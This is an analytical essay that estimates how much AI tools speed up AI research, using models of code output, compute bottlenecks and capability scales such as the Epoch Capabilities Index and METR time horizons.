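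Leading research requires good judgement about what to try next, which Anthropic has tested separately. It found 129 moments in real Claude Code sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

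Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher had chosen a poor next step. In a second set of 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A model's advice could therefore be valuable to a researcher who is stuck, but would rarely improve on good work.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

In a note from July 2026, Kwa derives his estimate of a roughly 2.5-fold uplift from Anthropic's eightfold growth in code. He divides research into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He then combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, the kind of formula that earlier combined labour and compute:

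Y = C^b × R^(1 − b)

Here Y is the researcher's output, C is the amount of code, R is the amount of everything else, and b is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If code grows by a factor M and everything else stays the same, the researcher uplift U is:

U = M^b

If code grows eightfold (M = 8) and b = 0.5, output grows by a factor of U = √8, or about 2.8. Eightfold growth is three doublings, each of which raises output by about 41%.

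This is a larger gain than Amdahl's law would allow, since a researcher who codes for half her week and keeps doing the same mix of work can at most double her output. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. For example, she might build and test five versions of an idea instead of spending days deciding which one is best.

Kwa chose 0.5 for b because it is roughly the median of the values people tell him are reasonable, and he is quite unsure about it. The choice matters a great deal, since the same eightfold growth gives an uplift of 1.9 if b is 0.3 and 4.3 if b is 0.7.

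Eight is also an average over all contributors. Suppose one engineer in ten merges 53 times as much code as before and the other nine merge three times as much. The average is still 8, but the formula gives an uplift of 7.3 for the first engineer and 1.7 for each of the others, which averages only 2.3.

### When code can't easily replace other work

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, written σ, is 1. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. If the time needed to produce a given amount of code falls by 1% relative to other work, people who divide their time well increase the ratio of code to other work by σ per cent. When σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Higher values mean that one can replace the other more easily.

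Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a function that allows any constant elasticity, usually called CES. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way both before and after AI, then:

U = [b × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic has published M but not g. For each value of σ, one can find the g that produces M = 8 and then calculate U. These are Kwa's results for b = 0.5:

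| Elasticity σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work. Growth in code reflects both how fast coding has become and how much time researchers choose to spend on it, and the two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move most of their time away from coding, so code output can grow eightfold only if AI has made each hour of coding enormously more productive. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend more time on it, so a much smaller speedup per hour is enough to produce eight times the code.

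They cancel so neatly partly by luck. Kwa shows that, for elasticities near 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M. This expression is zero when M is about 7.4, which is close to 8.

Even so, Kwa argues that code output is a better starting point than coding speed. If coding became eight times as fast per hour, the formula would give an uplift of 2.2 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5 for an elasticity of 2. An eightfold increase in code output would give a narrower range, from 2.75 to 2.91.

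With an elasticity of zero, M can't reach 8. If coding became instantaneous, a researcher who used to spend half her time on it could spend all her time on other work and do twice as much of it. She would then need only twice as much code. In general, M can't exceed 1/(1 − b), which is 2 when b is 0.5. Kwa also thinks it unlikely that Anthropic's contributors code more than 23 times as fast as before or spend less than 17% of their time coding, so he puts the elasticity at 0.5 or higher.

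That conclusion depends on researchers writing code only when it is worth their time. Someone confident that code can't replace good ideas could accept the same data and conclude that much of the new code is useless.

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa models this by dividing coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If each kind took half the coding time before AI, eightfold growth requires low-stakes code to go 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Most of the additional lines are then low-stakes code, which is less valuable, and the uplift falls to about 2.5. It ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 if low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time.

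### Wordy code, trivial code and pleasant work

AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and Kwa estimates that they wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, and the square root of that is an uplift of 2.1. The ends of the interval give uplifts of 2.6 and 1.8. With the split between low-stakes and high-stakes code, 1.83 gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

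Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the eightfold figure by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. Even if that first increase was all padding, output has since grown by a further factor of 3.2, which would give an uplift of 1.8. But Kwa concedes that people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could make it more bloated even if the model's style stays the same.

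Researchers could measure wordiness by sampling human and AI code, having a model delete every unnecessary line, and comparing how much remains. Instead of counting lines, they could also estimate the hours of human work in each change, as Epoch AI did for Codex. But the models that made those estimates were given each file's line count, so longer code may still have led to higher estimates.

Even concise code can be nearly useless if it comes from a Cadillac task. Kwa gives the example of people at METR redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The formula allows for some of this by valuing each additional line less than the one before. Kwa also argues that such code must have some value. If AI lets someone write it 25 times as fast and she still thinks it is worth her time, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the code she would otherwise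 have written by hand.

That argument fails if people write code because they enjoy it. Suppose AI makes coding so pleasant that a researcher raises its share of her week from 50% to 70%, and so does 60% as much of everything else. If she still produces eight times as much code, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 2.2 instead of 2.8. Time records alone couldn't show whether she moved towards coding because she enjoys it or because it was the best use of her time. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as AI improves.

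Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, is one of the METR colleagues who dispute Kwa's estimate. He finds a twofold uplift for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. He wrote that in the early days of AI improving AI, "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has very little value, real code has grown only about 2.7 times, and the formula gives 1.6. Rush is also more worried about whom the average covers. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, and if the largest gains were in product work, they would be weak evidence about research. Kwa agrees that this would lower the estimate for research but thinks such problems are unlikely to change the result much.

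For a rough comparison from another company, EconoTimes reports that the median researcher in OpenAI's November report said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. Kwa defines uplift as everyone working faster, which is usually worth more than an equal increase in headcount, so the figure would be somewhat lower on his definition. But the question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues.

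Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because he assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also made people 1.3 times as productive at everything else, the basic result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. The shrinking demand for technical help at OpenAI suggests agents save time on other work. Overall, an uplift of around two at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 seems quite plausible, and 1.5 or 3 would not be very surprising. The research speedup would be smaller than the uplift, because research also needs compute.

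### From 8 times the code to 45 times

Anthropic's figure for the third quarter is much harder to interpret. Code per engineer passed 45 times the old level, whereas growth at the rate of either of the two previous quarters would have brought it to between 11 and 19 times. The filing describes code that engineers contributed and the June post describes code that they merged, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same thing.

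At M = 45, the lucky cancellation is gone. The expression that determines how much the elasticity matters is about forty times as large as it was at M = 8. Kwa's equations, again with b = 0.5, now give very different answers:

| Elasticity σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
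| 2 | About 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

Engineers are unlikely to spend almost none of their time on code, as in the first row, or almost all of it, as in the last. The middle row is more believable, but its uplift drops from 6.7 to 3.5 if the code is 1.83 times as wordy as before and half of the rest is worthless.

The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally reported in the autumn would be hard to reach through code alone. If the elasticity is 1 and each new line of code is as useful as the old ones, AI would also have to make people about three times as productive at everything else to reach it.

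## How computing power limits the gain from faster researchers

Researchers who get more done with AI soon need more chips, because theory rarely predicts which ideas will improve a model, so they have to test them. This testing uses most of a laboratory's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't produce a public model.

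The researchers Forethought interviewed expected experiments to remain a bottleneck even if a company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much mental labour.

Amdahl's law gives a simple estimate of how much the chips hold research back. Suppose a project takes ten days, of which people work for five and wait for experiments for five. If people work 2.8 times as fast, which was Kwa's basic estimate for Anthropic, their part takes 1.8 days and the project takes 6.8. That is about 1.5 times as fast as before. If their part took no time at all, the project would still take five days, so it could never go more than twice as fast. In general, if human work fills a share p of the time and goes k times as fast, the whole project goes S times as fast:

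S = 1 / (p/k + 1 − p)

This assumes that people run the same experiments as before, only sooner. But they could spend some of the saved time choosing better experiments or getting more out of the results. They could also start a second project while the first one runs, though if the chips are already busy, that only lengthens the queue.

### Greenblatt's approximation

Ryan Greenblatt allows for such adjustments with a Cobb-Douglas function in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

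pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here is the factor by which everyone's work speeds up, and compute is the factor by which their computing power for experiments increases. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If compute stays the same, multiplying labour by 2.8 multiplies the pace by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, and doubling the pace requires multiplying labour by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

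The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement. He considers values for labour as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 "somewhat plausible", and they give quite different answers:

| Exponent on labour | Pace with 2.8 times the labour | Labour needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 10.1 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 times |

OpenAI's November survey provides a rough check on Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for working speed. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, for the best coding agents. If those two losses are equally bad, then 0.6^a = 0.7^(1 − a), where a is the exponent on labour, so a is about 0.41. The exponent on working speed should be somewhat higher, since a gain in speed is usually worth more than an equal percentage gain in headcount. The result is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's 0.55, though the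 two medians may not describe any one person's preferences.

The choice of exponent affects how worried a company should be about a given uplift. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs. Doubling the overall pace of progress would then require methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3 times the labour. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview put the required uplift at roughly ten times what the company was observing. If that refers to the fourfold gain its staff reported, doubling would take 40 times the labour. That would imply an exponent on labour of only about 0.25, using Greenblatt's split between methods and training runs. Greenblatt doubts that that much labour is necessary and wants Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

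In practice, compute is growing too, and Kwa points out that it is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes research about 1.6 times faster each year with no change in researcher uplift. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, with AI tools accounting for only a factor of two, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

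### When labour can't replace compute

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. People who expect a compute bottleneck think the two are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. The CES function, which Kwa used for code and other work, can represent this too. With equal weights on labour L and compute K, the pace of research Y is:

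Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If the elasticity of substitution σ between labour and compute is below 1 and compute is fixed, the pace of research cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting value, however much labour the laboratory adds.

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 2.8 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.67 | 10 | None |
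| 0.83 | 1.63 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.59 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The row for an elasticity of 0.5 matches the ten-day project exactly. With an elasticity of 0.2, making researchers 2.8 times as fast speeds up research by only 18%, and making them even faster would add almost nothing.

With 2.8 times the labour, the pace of research varies by less than 15% across elasticities between 0.5 and 1. Nobody can measure the pace that precisely, so today's speedup is weak evidence of whether the ceiling is 2 or 32. The difference would become obvious only after labour had grown much further.

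### What laboratories buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a company can replace labour with compute, the more it should have increased its compute per employee in response, with almost no change if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

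This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other. But useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, so Whitfill and Wu also made an estimate that replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its main training run. Training runs grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute became cheaper. This time the elasticity was −0.10. In theory it cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers does not speed up research unless the number of experiments also grows.

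The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they concede that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is also doubtful. If 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, research compute was nine times training compute, though the two sources may define research compute differently.

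Other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. At 0.89, labour and compute are complements, although with equal weights the ceiling would still be in the hundreds.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive, and the review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the wider evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. Some models assume an answer. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes experimental compute but not researchers in its equation for progress in methods. Past data can't easily rule out this assumption, because laboratories hired people and bought chips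 at the same time.

An experiment could separate the two. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to be informative. With equal weights, twice the labour raises the pace by 41% if the elasticity is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and few managers could distinguish between those gains.

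### Davidson's replies to the bottleneck objection

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against a low ceiling on the pace of research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He is replying to Epoch AI, which borrowed an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value held for AI, research could reach only about six times its present pace. Other estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between 2 and about 100 times the present pace.

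Davidson doubts that such numbers apply to AI research. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey he cites was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever is plentiful. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish the right figure for AI.

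He also argues that compute matters because experiments need it, and better methods reduce how much each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that the same improvement also makes the laboratory's largest model better, so experiments close to that model's size still need as much compute as before.

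Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments can't be essential. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. If they were the bottleneck, progress in methods should have slowed, and he thinks it hasn't. This is better evidence than an analogy with factories, but it doesn't show what happens when compute is fixed. Over the same decade, the leading companies acquired far more chips and hired many more researchers, which could have kept progress from slowing.

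Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He presents this as a rough judgement and accepts that compute could become a hard limit much sooner.

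Greenblatt and Lifland argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that if a laboratory with fewer and slower researchers would make much less progress than today's laboratories with the same compute, then one with many fast automated researchers should make much more. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow if labour and compute are complements. With an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.5 and equal weights, researchers who were ten times slower would cut the pace to 18% of its present level, while researchers who were ten times faster would raise it only 1.8-fold. It would not be a strange coincidence if today's laboratories were near the point where extra labour stops helping much, because a company that divides its budget sensibly buys more of whichever input is holding it back.

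### Gains that appear only at large scale

The sceptic's point about near-frontier experiments would be much weaker if small experiments were a reliable guide to large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how far improvements in training depend on scale. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and of the LSTM, an older design it replaced. They also removed newer features from the Transformer to see how much each contributed.

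Most of the features saved less than half of the compute needed to reach a given performance. The change from LSTM to Transformer saved more, and its value grew with scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that early Transformers were 352 times as efficient as LSTMs. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers reconstruct.

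The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the large multipliers depend on extrapolating far beyond that size. If the measured difference in how the two designs scale were 25% larger or smaller, the multipliers would change, but the two innovations would still account for most of the gain. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it may not describe how methods improve now.

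Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods could slow substantially if compute stops growing. Part of past progress came from old ideas becoming more valuable as training runs got bigger, and that part would stop. But a fixed amount of compute can still be large. A company that had invented the Transformer in 2023 could have gained the full factor of 352 on the chips it already had.

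The harder problem is finding such ideas. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important innovation may look modest in a small trial, or even make a small model worse. But the Transformer was already well ahead in their smallest comparisons, and they could see its lead widen without training a large model. Researchers who test an idea at several small sizes may therefore catch many of the improvements that depend on scale, though not those that help only large models.

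### Getting more from the same chips

In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the useful research from each chip would make research about 1.4 times as fast. AI agents could help people do this, but several studies from 2026 found that agents working alone waste a lot of compute.

*ComputeWise* (2026) gave agents nine research tasks on a simulated GPU (the type of chip most AI research uses) that replayed the results of real runs. Agents without special help spent 52% of their GPU time on required work and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the GPU idle for the other 26%. The median run took 1.44 times as long as a comparison schedule. These figures probably overstate the usual waste, because the tasks were ones where waste had persisted and the comparison schedule used job lengths that the agents weren't told.

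Waste on that scale could cancel much of the benefit of faster labour. If a laboratory's agents made good use of only 52% of its compute, and its people had previously wasted none, 2.8 times the labour would multiply the pace of research by about 1.3 instead of 1.8. People also leave chips idle and run pointless experiments, so the actual loss would be smaller.

Some of the waste looks easy to fix. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) found that agents solved the same bugs over and over because those exploring different approaches didn't share what they had learned. Agents also often failed to tune their models' settings, even with plenty of compute left. A shared debugging assistant, better instructions and a better search method recovered wasted compute. The tasks involved tables of data, where experiments need far less compute than in language-model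 research.

Choosing good experiments is harder for AI agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research problems on much faster GPUs. An automated reviewer's score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, which suggests that poor experimental design limited the agent more than a lack of compute did. The scores are only a rough guide, because automated reviewers in the study were too generous to papers by agents.

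*AIRA_2* (2026) found the opposite on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where its agent kept improving with more compute. With eight GPUs, the agent could run about eight times as many experiments in the same time as with one. The results may differ because a competition provides a score to improve, and even unimaginative experiments can raise it, whereas in open-ended research the agent has to work out what is worth testing. AIRA_2's gains also came from using more chips, so they don't show how to get around a fixed supply of them.

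For now, agents may save more compute by advising people than by doing research on their own. In Anthropic's test of research judgement, Mythos Preview usually suggested a better next step when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Avoiding a detour can mean running fewer experiments, but Anthropic didn't report how much compute this would have saved.

AI can also make training software more efficient. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. Larger savings are possible, but some have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, perfect code can only double its speed. They expect AI to help most where results take little computing power to check, such as in speeding up finished models, and less with new network designs,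 which take a lot to test.

Running AI agents also takes compute. If it took a fifth of the compute that a laboratory would otherwise use for experiments, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would go about 10% slower than if the laboratory had the same labour and used all of that compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute laboratories use to run models for research.

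## How AI capability is put on a numerical scale

If AI is speeding up research, models should also improve faster. Measuring how fast they improve requires a scale that covers both old and new models, and few single benchmarks last long enough to provide one. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Most claims of acceleration therefore use one of two longer scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon measures models by how long the same tasks take people.

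### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI uses item response theory, which Epoch AI describes as a way to compare students who took different exams. In its simplest form, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put an AI model in the student's place and a whole benchmark in the question's:

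score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If k is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below.

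Suppose an older model, Ash, scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. A newer model, Birch, has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%. Assume both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0. Ash's 73% puts it one unit above the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1. Its 27% puts it one unit below the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Birch scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 2. The formula predicts that Birch would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

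Ash took both benchmarks, so the benchmarks share a scale. A third model that took only the easy benchmark and scored 50% would have a capability of 0, two units below Birch, even though it and Birch took no benchmark in common. The distances also depend on the slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2, the same scores would put Ash and Birch only half a unit apart.

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best match the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's current index uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

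The zero point and the size of the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because a different zero point would change the percentage. The scale has no maximum. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, just behind the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes models it has not released.

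A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the overall index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software engineering.

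Joining benchmarks reduces the problem of saturation but doesn't remove it. With a slope of 1, a model three units above a benchmark scores 95%, and a model four units above it scores 98%. On a hundred questions, that one-unit difference in capability is only three answers, and a few faulty questions could hide it. Most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, so their scores give little information about how hard those benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

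The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in benchmark design. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard measures precisely, but only for models near that level. Varying the difficulty widely covers more models but leaves few questions suited to each. Adding questions helps in both cases.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An ECI score of 150 doesn't indicate what a model can do. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in minutes and hours of human work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

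Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, and hired people with relevant skills to do them against the clock. Five of the tasks show the range:

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
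| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster on a GPU |

About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually several times each, and a program scores the results.

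The next step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time in minutes, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give the formula in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

This is the same kind of logistic curve as the ECI's, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. The value of α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

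For an invented model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4.3 hours | 23% |
| 17 hours | 8% |

The horizon calculation doesn't include the time the AI takes, so a horizon of 64 minutes does not mean that the model works for 64 minutes. This model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 13 minutes, so it can't be trusted with every job of up to an hour. That gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

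As of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These figures are now largely outdated.

### Running out of long tasks

The original tasks soon became too easy. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for recent models more precise, but only briefly. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described the benchmark as nearly saturated.

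The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. METR's latest estimate is that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, the uncertainty about one model equals about 13 months of progress.

The interval is wide because few tasks are hard enough to show where the model starts to fail. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. A few more successes or failures could move the 50% point by many hours. Human completion times for long tasks are also more likely to be guesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated 29% of the human times in the full 228-task set, because METR had too few successful attempts or no valid ones.

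Measuring those times takes a lot of human labor. The 2025 results relied on more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Having four people attempt each of fifty 30-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, and many of the attempts would fail. In one of the original task sets, only about half of the attempts succeeded.

METR published a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026 to address the shortage of long ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set,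 but these times are estimates. METR has therefore reduced the shortage partly by relying more on judgement about how long tasks take.

Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the old seven-month rate. The essay *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated tenfold annual growth from the January revision. The November estimate supports that rate using harder tasks, but doesn't by itself show that progress sped up again during 2026.

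The old and new horizons are also hard to reconcile. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, the best models would have been well above 50 hours by November. The estimate for Opus 4.6 may have been too high, which its interval easily allows, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November result is close to her January prediction, though she made it before METR changed the tasks.

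### Whose hours?

The time a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real tasks from METR's own codebase, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, so the same model could have a very different time horizon depending on whom METR timed.

This affects the horizons much more than their growth rate. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to test the effect of several such errors. An error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less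 than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for harder tasks. If it had, METR would be underestimating how long the long tasks take, and therefore how fast horizons grow. Guessed times for the longest tasks could cause an error in either direction.

Human comparisons may also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. If a model can complete a task that people can't, METR has to estimate the human time instead of measuring it.

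### Tasks tidier than real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and need little background knowledge, and most have results that a program can check. Much real work is different. An engineer fixing a bug in a familiar system may remember similar bugs and know whether the company would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that tidy tasks overstate what models can do, but not necessarily how fast they improve. However, even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the result may not apply to work where success is a matter of opinion.

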